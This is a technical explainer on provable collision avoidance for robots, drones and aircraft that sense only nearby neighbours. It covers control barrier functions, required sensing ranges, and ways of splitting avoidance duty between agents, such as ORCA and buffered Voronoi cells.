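# Can Safety Be Guaranteed When Each Agent Sees Only Its Neighbours? Collision Avoidance Under Local Observation

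## What does it mean to guarantee safety from local observations?

Collision avoidance under local observation is a problem in robotics and control theory. Several agents (robots, drones, cars or simulated versions of them) move through a shared space towards their own goals, and each can measure only what is near it. The task is to find a control rule that each agent can run by itself, and to prove that agents running it never collide. *Decentralized Navigation Functions for Multiple Robotic Agents with Limited Sensing Capabilities*, by Dimarogonas and Kyriakopoulos, was motivated by keeping aircraft apart and steering teams of micro-robots. Later applications include warehouse fleets and drone swarms.

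A central computer that tracks and plans for every agent would avoid the difficulty. Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) grant in *R3R* that such planners can give strong guarantees, but object that they scale badly and that one failed node can stop the whole system.

### The requirement

An agent's state is the list of numbers that gives its current position and, where they matter, its velocity or heading. The joint state combines the states of all agents. For 100 robots on a floor, each with two numbers for position and two for velocity, the joint state has 400 numbers. A robot's local observation contains only its own state and the states, or just the positions, of its neighbours, which are the agents within its sensing radius R. Where agents send each other messages, a communication radius similarly limits which agents can exchange them.

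The safety distance D is the least separation that two agents must keep. Writing p_i for the position of agent i, the requirement is

‖p_i(t) − p_j(t)‖ ≥ D for every pair i ≠ j and every time t ≥ 0.

Other papers write D as D_s, δ or 2r. They use 2r because two discs of radius r touch when their centres are 2r apart. The survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classes the separation requirement as a global property, because one agent's state is not enough to check it.

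Still, there is good reason to hope that local observations suffice, because the requirement on the joint state is made up of separate requirements on pairs of agents. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and any one agent belongs to only 99 of them. Most of those 99 partners are usually far away, and agents with limited speed cannot close a large gap in the next instant. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2017) shows how to calculate a sufficient distance for robots with limited speed and acceleration from those limits. Beyond that distance, a pair satisfies the paper's safety condition whatever either robot does, so each robot can leave the other out of its calculations.

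Nearby pairs are the difficult case. Suppose two robots approach each other head-on along a narrow aisle, each moving at 2 m/s and able to brake at 1 m/s². Each needs 2 metres to stop under full braking, so together they need a gap of at least 4 metres. If the gap is only 3 metres, they can no longer avoid a collision. If it is 6 metres, the first robot's safety depends on what the other does, which the first does not control and may not be able to predict. If the other keeps coming at 2 m/s, the first has to brake and then back away until it matches that speed, which uses up 8 metres. A third robot close behind the first makes this worse, because the first can then no longer back away.

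### Three models of motion

How much of this a proof has to face depends on the model of motion behind it.

- In a single integrator the controller sets the velocity directly, so an agent can stop or reverse at once.
- In a double integrator the controller sets the acceleration, so an agent needs time and room to stop.
- A Dubins vehicle moves at constant speed and can only steer, at a limited turning rate, much like a fixed-wing aircraft.

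Dimarogonas and Kyriakopoulos work with single integrators. Wang and colleagues chose double integrators because, without acceleration limits, robots could avoid every collision by setting their velocities to zero. A Dubins vehicle cannot stop, so when it has to wait, it needs enough free space to circle.

### Barrier functions, and a robot driving at a wall

Control theorists usually prove that something never happens by working with sets of states. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. A team is safe if some forward-invariant set of joint states contains every permitted starting state and no collision states.

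The most common tool for this is the control barrier function. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive on the chosen set and negative outside it. At every state, some control within the agent's power must also achieve

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes as the agent moves, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = kh, where k is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall quickly deep inside the set, where h is large, but not at all at the edge, where h is zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the rule for the edge back to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. Some later versions required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which is more than safety needs. If h measures the distance to an obstacle, a robot under that rule could never move closer to it. The condition with α lets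 the robot approach, and any controller that meets it still keeps the set forward invariant, provided the controller varies smoothly enough with the state and h has a non-zero slope along the edge.

For example, a robot driving straight at a wall must stop at a margin D from it, and s is the distance left before that margin. If the robot controls its velocity directly, h = s works as the barrier function. At approach speed v, dh/dt = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ ks, a speed limit that falls as the robot gets closer. With k equal to 1 per second, the robot may drive at 10 m/s with 10 metres left and at 1 m/s with 1 metre left, and it must stand still at the margin. A robot that always drives at the limit follows the curve s(t) = s(0)e^(−kt), so it approaches the margin but never reaches it. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) likewise describes the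 condition informally as letting the barrier value decay, but no faster than an exponential curve.

The old rule fails if the robot has momentum and can brake at only 2 m/s². It still allows 10 m/s at 10 metres, but the robot needs 25 metres to stop from that speed. The proof was correct for the single integrator but does not apply to this robot. Distance alone no longer works as a barrier function because the robot now controls its acceleration, which does not immediately change dh/dt. If the robot is already going too fast, no control input satisfies the barrier condition.

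The remedy is to include speed in h. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2a) metres, where a is the braking limit, so the robot can still stop in time as long as v ≤ √(2as). That suggests h = √(2as) − v. At 10 metres this allows about 6.3 m/s, and once h falls to zero the condition requires the robot to brake as hard as it can. Wang and colleagues use this construction for pairs of robots. In their version, s is the gap between the robots minus D, v is the speed at which the gap closes, and a is the sum of the two braking limits, which assumes that both robots will brake.

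### The safety filter

Most robots already have a nominal controller, which steers them to their goals and may take no account of collisions. A safety filter corrects its commands before they reach the motors. At each step the filter looks for the control u that minimises

‖u − u_nom‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where u_nom is the command from the nominal controller, and u must also respect the limits of the motors. Take the velocity-controlled robot again, 3 metres from its margin with k = 1. A command of 2 m/s passes through unchanged. The filter cuts a command of 5 m/s to 3 m/s, the closest value that the condition allows.

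For a wide class of machines the condition is linear in u, so the search is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Wang and colleagues timed two versions of their filter on a laptop for a team of 100 robots. Each step took 238 milliseconds when one computer handled the whole team and considered only nearby pairs, and 8 milliseconds when each robot solved its own small problem.

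The filter does not ensure that robots make progress. Computer scientists distinguish safety, which means that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness, which means that something good eventually happens. Two robots that stop facing each other and never move again are in a deadlock, which satisfies the safety requirement but not liveness.

With several agents there is one barrier function for each pair. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) starts from the plainest one, which in the present notation is h_ij = ‖p_i − p_j‖² − D². For agents that control their velocities, its rate of change is

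dh_ij/dt = 2(p_i − p_j) · (v_i − v_j).

This formula contains both velocities, but agent i sets only its own. The wall did not pose this problem because it does not move. Each neighbour also adds a constraint that rules out some of the controls agent i could use. Wang and colleagues warn that as a swarm grows, the constraints may rule out every control, so that the filter cannot return one.

### Guarantees and safety rates

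A safety guarantee is a proof that no collision occurs from any permitted starting state, as long as the stated assumptions hold. A safety rate is the measured share of agents or runs that stayed free of collisions. Many papers report both, and a high rate is easy to mistake for a proof.

R3R illustrates the difference between a proof and simulation results. In this method, each agent commits to a trajectory that is safe for all future time, sends it to its neighbours, and plans only within a distance that depends on its communication radius. Vielmetti and colleagues prove that agents following the protocol never collide. They also simulated it with up to 128 Dubins vehicles, running each scenario five times, and recorded no safety violations. Five clean runs alone are weak evidence, since at 95% confidence they are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45% per run. The theorem is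 the reason to expect no collision in a sixth run. The simulations help check the software and show that most vehicles reach their destinations, including 97% in the most crowded scenario.

For comparison, Vielmetti and colleagues ran a predictive controller, which repeatedly optimises a short stretch of future motion. It treated avoiding collisions with neighbours as a hard constraint, relaxed only when it found no solution, but it had no proof of long-term safety. With a communication radius of 2, its safety rate was 100% for 4 agents. The rate fell to 37.5% for 16 agents with the same radius because agents got into states with no safe way out, a problem that the 4-agent result had not revealed.

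Methods that learn a barrier function from data fall between the two. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) train a neural network as the barrier function and prove that a function which meets their conditions at every state keeps a team of any size safe. However, training only penalises violations at the states it samples, so a trained network may still break the conditions elsewhere. Their experiments, with up to 1,024 agents, therefore report safety rates. Garg and colleagues likewise credit learned certificates in general with guarantees in theory but not in practice.

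### Seeing a neighbour and hearing from it

An agent can sense where a neighbour is and perhaps how fast it is moving. Through messages, it can also learn what the neighbour intends to do. R3R's proof relies on this additional information. It assumes that messages arrive instantly, that agents within range can exchange any amount of data, and that no two of them change their plans at the same moment.

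Dimarogonas and Kyriakopoulos assume much less. Each of their agents knows the positions of the others inside its sensing zone but not any other agent's destination, though it must still know the total number of agents. *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) considers agents that cannot exchange plans or intentions, and says that combining strong guarantees with planning several steps ahead is still a challenge for them. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) claims such guarantees using only neighbours' states and finite-range sensing.

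The terms "decentralised" and "distributed" don't reliably distinguish these settings. Garg and colleagues call a system decentralised if its agents only sense, and distributed if they also communicate, but they acknowledge that the literature has no agreed usage. R3R is described as decentralised even though its agents exchange whole trajectories. It is more reliable to compare what each agent is assumed to know.

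### What a local proof has to settle

Any such proof leaves several matters open. The sensing range must leave an agent enough room to react once a neighbour comes into view, and Zhang and colleagues assume that it does. The agents must divide responsibility between them, since each pair shares one condition and each agent controls only its own half of it. At least one control must satisfy the constraints from all of an agent's neighbours at once.

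The list of constraints also changes abruptly whenever a neighbour enters or leaves the sensing radius. If the barrier function jumps at that moment, it could go from positive to negative even though no agent has done anything wrong. The example of the robot at the wall also assumed that its distance was measured exactly. If the sensor overestimates that distance by half a metre, the same filter, working as designed, can let the robot stop half a metre inside its margin.

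## How far must an agent be able to see?

The narrow aisle is the simplest case. Two robots drive towards each other at speed v, and neither knows about the other until their centres are R apart. Both then brake at a, the hardest they can, and each covers v²/(2a) before it stops. Together they use up v²/a, and they must still be D apart when they stand still. The least sensing radius is therefore

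R ≥ D + v²/a.

With v = 2 m/s, a = 1 m/s² and a safety distance of D = 0.5 m, the robots need to see 4.5 m.

Suppose their sensors reach only 3 m. If both robots brake at their limit as soon as they detect each other, the distance between them after t seconds is 3 − 4t + t² metres. It falls to the safety distance after 0.78 seconds, when they are still closing at nearly 2.5 m/s. A better controller would not help, because the robots cannot brake harder or sooner and the aisle leaves no room to swerve.

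*SEAMLiS* (Kim, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that explore unmapped space. For a fixed obstacle, it requires a sensing range of only r + v²/(2a), where r is the clearance to keep. With r = 0.5 m, this is 2.5 m. A robot with the same 3-metre sensor can therefore stop for any fixed obstacle straight ahead but still collide with an identical robot.

Speed matters most because the formula squares it. At 4 m/s, the two robots in the aisle would need to see 16.5 m. The formula also assumes that both robots brake immediately, so the required distance is longer if a neighbour keeps coming or sensor data arrives late.

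### When a robot can ignore a neighbour

A safety filter needs to know more than the last moment at which braking still works. It checks a barrier condition for each pair of robots, so it must know which pairs it can leave out. Wang and colleagues answer this for double integrators. In the present notation, with a_i for the acceleration limit of robot i, their pairwise barrier function is

h_ij = √(2(a_i + a_j)(‖p_i − p_j‖ − D)) + (p_i − p_j)·(v_i − v_j) / ‖p_i − p_j‖.

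This is √(2as) − v from the robot at the wall, written out for two moving robots. The filter enforces dh_ij/dt ≥ −γh_ij³, where the designer chooses the positive constant γ. Robot i then needs to consider only the robots within the neighbourhood radius

N_i = D + [∛(2(a_i + a_max)/γ) + w_i + w_max]² / (2(a_i + a_min)).

Here w_i is the top speed of robot i, w_max is the highest top speed in the team, and a_min and a_max are the team's lowest and highest acceleration limits.

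In the simple case where all robots have the same acceleration limit a and top speed v, two robots never close faster than 2v, so at distance d the barrier function h is at least √(4a(d − D)) − 2v, which grows with distance. The barrier condition lets h fall at a rate of up to γh³. Beyond the radius, h cannot fall faster than 4a, even if both robots accelerate towards each other. The radius is the distance at which γh³ reaches 4a for a pair closing at full speed. Pairs farther apart therefore satisfy the condition automatically, so the proof still holds without their constraints.

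For identical robots the radius simplifies to

N = D + (∛(4a/γ) + 2v)² / (4a).

As γ grows, the cube root shrinks towards zero and N approaches D + v²/a, the head-on result. For the robots in the aisle, N is 9.5 m with γ = 0.5 s/m² and 6.75 m with γ = 4 s/m². Wang and colleagues suggest choosing γ so that N fits inside the sensing range. For these robots, that works only if the sensing range is longer than the braking limit of 4.5 m, and a large γ makes them brake later and harder.

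Suppose γ is 4 and the sensor's range is 5 m, which lies between the two distances. Two robots approaching each other at full speed can still stop, and h is still positive when they first detect each other. But neither filter slows its robot before that point, so both robots must immediately brake at about 0.91 m/s². With a range of 6.75 m, the constraint has no effect when it first appears, and it tightens gradually as the robots approach.

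The formula uses the extreme values across the whole team, so adding one faster robot enlarges every robot's radius. The paper sets speed and acceleration limits separately for each axis of the floor, but its proof treats them as limits in every direction. A robot moving diagonally could go 41% faster than the proof assumes, so a designer should apply the limits to total speed and total acceleration.

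### When the barrier condition cannot be computed

An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so it needs a different way to get out of trouble. Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues (2019), in *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications*, let an engineer choose an evasive manoeuvre in advance, such as a steady turn. Their aircraft have a minimum speed above zero and limits on how fast they can turn and climb. The barrier function is the smallest margin that two aircraft would ever have if both began the manoeuvre now and continued it for ever:

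h = the minimum over all τ ≥ 0 of d(τ) − D,

where d(τ) is their predicted distance after τ seconds. If the aircraft really fly the manoeuvre, h cannot fall, since the flight still ahead of them is part of the flight that h already covered. So whenever h is zero or positive, at least one control satisfies the barrier condition. The aircraft need not fly the manoeuvre itself, because the filter may pick any permitted control.

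That proof assumes every aircraft senses all the others. *Safety With Limited Range Sensing Constraints For Fixed Wing Aircraft* (Squires, Konda and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption and begins with an example in which the guarantee fails.

Suppose the evasive manoeuvre is to fly straight on. Two aircraft are flying side by side in the same direction, too far apart to detect each other. If both flew straight on, they would never get closer, so h is large and positive. The nominal controllers then turn each aircraft through a quarter circle towards the other. The aircraft end the turn exactly R apart and facing each other. h has dropped to −D, because flying straight on would now bring them to the same point.

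At about 20 m/s and 13 degrees per second, each aircraft flies a circle of 88 m radius and finishes its quarter turn in 7 seconds. With a sensing range of 350 m and a safety distance of 5 m, h falls from about 521 m to −5 m before either aircraft detects the other.

The barrier condition would have ruled out those turns, but neither filter could evaluate it, because h and its rate of change depend on the other aircraft's position and heading, which were unknown. So h can meet the definition of a control barrier function at every state and still give no protection. The theorem covers only flights on which h stays at zero or above, so it does not cover this one, where h became negative. A negative h does not make a crash certain, since aircraft 350 m apart have plenty of room to turn away.

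A second example concerns comfort more than safety. Two aircraft fly head-on and avoid collision by turning. Their sensors reach just far enough that the turn still works when they detect each other. Until then, each follows its nominal command and flies straight at full speed. At detection, the constraint takes effect and immediately requires a hard turn. Squires and colleagues note that such abrupt changes could alarm passengers.

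### A barrier function that is flat out of range

Their remedy is to change the barrier function so that no aircraft needs to compute it out of range. They call a barrier function sensor compatible if it has the same positive value at every joint state that the sensors do not cover. A constant has zero rate of change, so out of range the barrier condition becomes 0 ≥ −α(h), which holds for any positive h and any control. A negative constant would make the condition impossible to satisfy. An aircraft that detects no others can therefore follow its nominal command without knowing where they are, and the filter has to enforce the condition only within range.

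The functions built from evasive manoeuvres are not generally sensor compatible, since their values vary with states that the sensors miss. Squires and colleagues therefore flatten h above a threshold ξ > 0. They also pick a fraction β between 0 and 1 and define a new function h̃:

- where h ≤ βξ, h̃ equals h;
- where h lies between βξ and ξ, h̃ equals ψ(h), a smooth curve whose slope falls from 1 to 0;
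- where h ≥ ξ, h̃ stays at the constant ψ(ξ).

They suggest a quadratic for ψ. For example, with ξ = 10 m and β = 0.5, h̃ equals h up to 5 m, then increases more and more slowly until h reaches 10 m, and stays at 7.5 m from there on.

The flattened function remains a valid barrier function. In the flat part, every control is allowed. In the curved part, the evasive manoeuvre still satisfies the condition because h does not decrease during the manoeuvre and ψ never slopes downwards. The function h̃ is also sensor compatible as long as **every joint state with h ≤ ξ lies within sensor range**, because any state out of range then has h > ξ and falls in the flat part.

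To apply the method, a designer chooses a threshold and checks that the sensors cover all the states at or below it. A larger threshold, if the sensor range allows one, preserves the original function over more states. Squires and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions that a linear α satisfies, h̃ permits every control that h permits, so flattening does not make the filter stricter. Flattening also removes the jump in the second example, because the constraint is inactive when a neighbour first comes into range.

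### Turning works and flying straight does not

The check fails when the manoeuvre is to fly straight on. If two aircraft face each other slightly more than R apart, flying straight on leads to a collision, so h = −D. This state is out of range, but its value is below every positive threshold, so no choice of ξ can satisfy the condition. Increasing the sensor range does not help, because the aircraft can always start farther apart.

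The turn succeeds because a turning aircraft stays close to where it began. If both aircraft turn for ever at the same rate, they fly circles of radius r₁ and r₂. Neither gets farther from its starting point than the diameter of its circle, so their distance can shrink by at most 2r₁ + 2r₂. The sensing range has to satisfy

√((R − 2r₁ − 2r₂)² − 4δ) > D,

where δ is a small constant that keeps h smooth. The difference between the two sides serves as the threshold ξ. With δ near zero, the requirement is simply R > D + 2r₁ + 2r₂.

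This result concerns one way of building a barrier function. It does not show that aircraft with short-range sensors are bound to collide, or that "fly straight" is a poor manoeuvre when sensing is unlimited. In their 2019 simulations, Squires and colleagues kept aircraft apart with either manoeuvre. For the straight version, they had to rotate the starting headings of two aircraft by 2 degrees, because aircraft pointing directly at each other would have started outside the safe set. For 20 aircraft, they used 25 degrees. In *Model Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers*, Squires and colleagues (2021) construct cases in which a barrier function labels two aircraft unsafe however far apart they start, and others in which the filter brings them closer to a collision than they would have come without it.

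### What the simulations tested

Squires and colleagues simulated two aircraft that start 400 m apart and fly towards each other's starting point. The turn in the barrier function has a speed of 16 m/s and a rate of 11.7 degrees per second, which gives a circle of about 78 m radius. For these values they report a threshold of R > 318.4.

The paper doesn't give a unit for this number or the safety distance used to calculate it. The 2019 paper uses the same aircraft and a safety distance of 5 m. With those values, the formula gives 318.4 m, including 313.4 m of room for the two turns.

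In tests at ranges from 319 m upwards, the aircraft kept their safety distance every time. The closest approach shrank towards D as the range fell to the threshold. The formula explains this trend. At a range of 319 m it sets ξ to only about 0.6 m, so the filter does not respond to the other aircraft until the predicted margin is smaller than that. At 350 m, ξ is about 32 m, so the filter can act much earlier.

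The experiment did not test shorter ranges, so it supports 318.4 m as sufficient but does not show that it is necessary. A head-on meeting is also far from the worst case for this manoeuvre. Two aircraft that meet nose to nose can begin the turn about 40 m apart and still keep 5 m between them. The full 318.4 m is for aircraft flying in opposite directions on widely separated tracks, with turning circles that extend towards each other.

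The required range also depends on the motion model, which lets an aircraft change speed instantly. An aircraft cruising at 25 m/s can therefore start its evasive turn at 16 m/s. If it had to turn at 25 m/s with the same turn rate, the range would rise to about 495 m.

In the second experiment, 20 aircraft, each with a sensing range of 350 m, start on a circle and all head for its centre. They stayed safely apart throughout. The starting distance from the centre is almost certainly 1250 metres, although the paper gives it as 1250 feet. At 1250 metres, neighbouring aircraft start 391 m apart and cannot sense each other, as the paper says. At 1250 feet (381 m), they would start only 119 m apart, well within range. The run shows that the method can work in a crowd, but it is a single scenario, and the range condition alone covers only pairs.

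### A camera that points the wrong way

The results so far assume sensors with equal range in all directions. Kim and colleagues' robots have cameras with a 70-degree field of view and a 4.5 m range. They drive at up to 1.5 m/s and brake at 2 m/s², so they can stop within 0.56 m, well within the camera's range. But each robot can turn its camera independently of its motion, and it points the camera at unexplored ground to map quickly. It may then drive sideways into an obstacle it never looked at.

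The remedy is to reserve distance for turning the camera. Let s be the distance along the planned path to the edge of the space that the robot knows to be free, and let θ be the angle by which this edge lies outside its view. With top speed v and camera turning rate ω, the robot must keep

s ≥ v²/(2a) + (v/ω)θ.

The second term is the distance the robot may travel while the camera turns. A supervisor predicts whether a later turn would still be in time and, if not, points the camera in the direction of travel.

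Kim and colleagues ran 100 simulated trials in each of six settings, which combined one, two or three robots with two ways of assigning goals. When the camera always turned towards unexplored areas, there were no collisions with one robot. With one of the goal-assignment methods, there were collisions in 47% of trials with two robots and in every trial with three. SEAMLiS had no collisions in any setting. Keeping the camera pointed in the direction of travel also led to no collisions, but those robots never finished mapping in the time allowed. For SEAMLiS, 100 trials without a collision are still compatible with a failure rate of about 3%, and its theorem assumes that some acceleration always satisfies all the constraints at once.

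### The manoeuvre sets the range

An evasive manoeuvre determines how much ground an agent may cover before it is out of danger. Two agents need to see each other across the safety distance plus the ground that both may cover. For two equal agents with all-round sensors that react at once, this gives:

| Evasive manoeuvre | Greatest distance from its start | Sufficient sensing range |
|---|---|---|
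| Brake at a | v²/(2a) | D + v²/a |
| Turn for ever at rate ω | 2v/ω | just over D + 4v/ω |
| Fly straight on for ever | unlimited | none is enough |

Control limits enter through a and ω. At a fixed turn rate, turning radius depends less strongly on speed than braking distance does. But an aircraft at a fixed bank angle turns more slowly the faster it flies, so its turning radius also grows with the square of its speed. Agents that share their plans face a different limit. In the R3R method of Vielmetti and colleagues, the communication radius restricts how far each planned trajectory may stray from its starting point.

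The 4.5 m in the aisle was likewise the range needed for braking. In an open hall the two robots could swerve instead. If they first see each other at 3 m and each immediately accelerates to its own right at 1 m/s², they pass with 0.53 m between their centres, just over the safety distance. This works only if both swerve to their own right or both to their own left. Otherwise they move towards the same side of the hall and collide.

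## Who gives way when neither agent knows what the other will do?

In the open hall, neither robot can choose a side for the other. Every pairwise constraint poses the same problem. For agents that control their velocities, the barrier condition for a pair is

2(p_i − p_j)·(v_i − v_j) ≥ −α(h_ij).

The inequality limits only the difference between the two velocities, so agent i cannot tell whether its own velocity is safe without knowing what agent j will do. If the agents cannot exchange messages, they need a rule fixed in advance that turns the joint condition into a separate one for each agent. Designers have done this by splitting the barrier constraint, the change of velocity or the space between the agents.

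### Splitting the barrier constraint

The simplest rule gives each agent half of the permitted decrease in h:

- agent i keeps 2(p_i − p_j)·v_i ≥ −α(h_ij)/2;
- agent j keeps 2(p_j − p_i)·v_j ≥ −α(h_ij)/2.

Adding the two lines gives back the joint condition. If both agents keep to their own line, h_ij never becomes negative.

Suppose two agents are 1.2 m apart and the safety distance is 1 m, so h = 1.2² − 1² = 0.44. With α(h) = h, each agent is allotted half of this, 0.22, and its constraint is 2 × 1.2 × c ≤ 0.22, where c is the speed at which it approaches the other. Each agent may therefore approach at up to about 0.092 m/s, and its sideways motion is not restricted. An agent needs to know its neighbour's position but not its velocity, because the constraint contains only the two positions and the agent's own velocity.

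Suppose one agent ignores the rule and approaches at 0.5 m/s. The joint condition allows a closing speed of only 0.183 m/s, so the other agent must retreat at about 0.317 m/s. To calculate its retreat speed, it has to measure its neighbour's velocity, which the half split does not require. If it only keeps to its own half, the gap shrinks to the safety distance in less than 0.4 seconds.

The exact shares matter less here than both agents accepting one. If each agent assumed the other was standing still and used the whole allowance, they could close at 0.367 m/s, twice what the joint condition permits, which is equivalent to replacing α with 2α. They would still never come closer than 1 m, because the allowance falls to zero at that distance. Agents with momentum lack this protection, because a wrong guess about who will brake uses up distance that they may not be able to regain.

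*Integrating Opinion Dynamics into Safety Control for Decentralized Airplane Encounter Resolution* (2025) applies the half split to aeroplanes, in a filter that imitates aviation's detect-and-avoid systems.

### Splitting the change of velocity

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which Van den Berg and colleagues published in 2011, works directly with velocities. It builds on the idea of the velocity obstacle. *Decentralized Probabilistic Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance Using Buffered Uncertainty-Aware Voronoi Cells* (Zhu, Brito and Alonso-Mora, 2022) traces this idea to work by Fiorini and Shiller in 1998. For a pair of agents, the velocity obstacle is the set of relative velocities that would bring them closer than a distance D within the next τ seconds if neither changed velocity.

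Each agent measures its neighbour's position and velocity and computes the relative velocity v_i − v_j. If this lies inside the velocity obstacle, the agent finds u, the smallest change that would take it to the edge. Agent i then makes half of that change and leaves the other half to agent j. Its new velocity must satisfy

(v_new − (v_i + u/2))·n ≥ 0,

where n is the unit vector that points straight out of the obstacle at that edge. Agent j uses the same formula with the signs of u and n reversed. Within these limits, each agent picks the velocity closest to the one it wanted. If the relative velocity is already safe, the same formula splits the remaining slack, so that each agent may use up half of it.

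Adding the two inequalities shows that the new relative velocity lies on the outer side of a line tangent to the velocity obstacle. The obstacle is convex, so it lies entirely on the other side of that line. The agents therefore stay at least D apart for τ seconds if they hold their new velocities, and they recompute long before then.

Suppose two agents are 5 m apart and approaching almost head-on at 1 m/s each, with D = 1 m and τ = 5 s. Their relative speed is 2 m/s. The dangerous directions form a cone whose half-angle has a sine of 1/5, so the smallest sufficient change is 2 × 1/5 = 0.4 m/s, almost all of it sideways. If each agent changes its velocity by 0.2 m/s, they pass 1 m apart. If only one does, they are on course to pass about 0.5 m apart. At its next update, that agent detects the remaining conflict and makes half of the correction still needed. Frequent updates can make up most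 of the shortfall if the neighbour holds a steady course, but not necessarily if it keeps turning towards the agent. An exactly head-on approach again requires both agents to pick matching sides.

Lyu, Dolan and Luo (2023), in *Decentralized Safe Navigation for Multi-agent Systems via Risk-aware Weighted Buffered Voronoi Cells*, point out that reciprocal methods assume the other agents reason symmetrically about avoiding collisions. ORCA's basic proof also assumes single integrators, though later versions handle wheeled robots and mixed teams. *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* argues that methods of this family typically do not handle hard limits on states and controls. In a dense crowd, the inequalities from several neighbours may also leave no permissible velocity. Barrier constraints can conflict in the same way.

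### Splitting the space

The third approach divides the floor. The Voronoi cell of an agent contains all points that are closer to it than to any other agent, so the boundary between two neighbours runs halfway between them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Fast, On-line Collision Avoidance for Dynamic Vehicles Using Buffered Voronoi Cells*, move each boundary back to make room for the agents' bodies. The buffered cell of agent i contains every point p for which

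(p_j − p_i)·p ≤ (p_j − p_i)·(p_i + p_j)/2 − (D/2)‖p_j − p_i‖ for every neighbour j.

Each agent plans its next movement inside its own cell. For the agents 1.2 m apart, the halfway line is 0.6 m from each and the buffer takes up 0.5 m of that, so each may move 0.1 m closer. If both do, they end up exactly 1 m apart.

The safety argument is purely geometric. Points in two neighbouring cells are always at least D apart, so agents that stay in their cells cannot collide. After moving, the agents compute new cells, and as long as they are still at least D apart, each agent's position lies in its own new cell. Standing still is therefore always allowed, and the same argument applies from the new positions.

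This method needs only the neighbours' positions, and Zhou and colleagues find that it requires computation of the same order as ORCA. But it relies on agents being able to stop instantly. The robots in the aisle need 2 m to stop, so they would overshoot a boundary 0.1 m ahead. Zhu and colleagues state that the basic guarantee fails for double integrators and for wheeled robots that cannot move sideways. In *Safe Distributed Lane Change Maneuvers for Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018) divide the control inputs instead of the floor. Their proof covers vehicles with higher-order linear dynamics, and each vehicle still needs to measure only its neighbours' relative positions.

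The boundary between two agents' cells need not be halfway between them. *Weighted Buffered Voronoi Cells for Distributed Semi-Cooperative Behavior* (Pierson, Schwarting and colleagues, 2021) gives a selfish or high-priority agent a larger cell but always keeps the buffer between cells. Lyu and colleagues give more room to agents that move fast or face many threats. Their formula compares two agents' total risk by adding up the risks from all the agents around each of them, so an agent would need to know about its neighbour's neighbours, which may be outside its own sensing range.

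Their published proof also has a gap. They claim that every agent's position always lies in its risk-weighted cell, but the inequality behind this claim fails when two agents are 1.2 m apart and have a relative velocity of 2 m/s perpendicular to the line between them, with D = 1 m and the paper's parameter γ set to 1. Their simulations with up to 16 robots do not fill this gap.

| What the agents split | What each observes about a neighbour | Motion models with a proof |
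|---|---|---|
| Barrier constraint | Position; also velocity if agents control acceleration | Single and double integrators |
| Change of velocity (ORCA) | Position and velocity | Single integrators, with later extensions |
| Space (buffered cells) | Position | Single integrators |
| Control inputs (buffered input cells) | Relative position | Higher-order linear dynamics |

Lyu and colleagues argue that cells suit mixed teams better than barrier methods with split constraints, which require every robot to run a barrier controller. Robots can indeed use different methods to choose paths within their cells, but each must still stay inside its own cell, so the cells give no protection from a robot that isn't programmed to do so.

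### Unequal shares for unequal robots

Robots may be unable to split the required braking equally if one can brake much harder than the other. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) tests a team of three small Khepera robots, which can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², and one larger Magellan robot, which is limited to 0.5 m/s². If a Khepera and the Magellan approach head-on and h reaches zero, they need a combined deceleration of 2.5 m/s². An equal split would require 1.25 m/s² from each, more than twice what the Magellan can do.

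The paper therefore gives robot i the share a_i/(a_i + a_j), where a_i is its acceleration limit, so robots with equal limits get half each. The Khepera gets 80% of the duty and the Magellan 20%, so at h = 0 each has to brake at exactly its own limit. Because the shares add up to one, the two separate constraints together again imply the joint constraint.

This split has three versions, which apply the shares to different terms of the constraint. All three need the neighbour's relative position and velocity. Two also need its acceleration limit, which a robot cannot see directly. The paper lists the remaining version as needing no information about the neighbour's limits, but its formula still contains the acceleration limit, which the robot can replace with an estimate. Wang and colleagues prove that the pair stays safe if neither robot overestimates the other's limit and both satisfy their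 constraints. A robot starts with a cautious estimate and raises it only when it sees the neighbour accelerate harder. This works if the measurements are accurate, but a noisy reading could make the robot overestimate how hard its neighbour can brake.

The robots may also use different values of γ, the constant that sets how quickly h may fall. Adding the two constraints gives the usual barrier condition with a weighted average of the two γ values. A designer can choose these values to give some robots priority over others. In a simulated encounter, the robot with the larger γ drove straight to its goal while the other moved around it.

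In the laboratory run, the four robots exchanged places across a rectangle without colliding. The Magellan kept moving forward while the Kheperas turned aside. The run shows that the unequal split can work on real robots whose motion only approximates a double integrator. But a motion-capture system tracked the robots' positions, so the run did not test whether onboard sensors could supply the same information.

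### When a neighbour does not give way

All of these rules depend on reciprocity, the assumption that each agent in a pair does its agreed share of the avoiding. Recall the robots in the aisle, which drive at 2 m/s, brake at 1 m/s² and must stay 0.5 m apart. If both brake, 4.5 m is enough. If one keeps coming, the other has to remove the whole closing speed of 4 m/s by itself. That takes 4 seconds, and the required distance becomes

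D + (2v)²/(2a) = D + 2v²/a = 8.5 m.

After those 4 seconds, the robot is back where it began braking and is moving backwards at its neighbour's speed, so the aisle behind it must be clear. In an open hall it could swerve instead, and about 4.1 m would be enough if the neighbour kept going straight.

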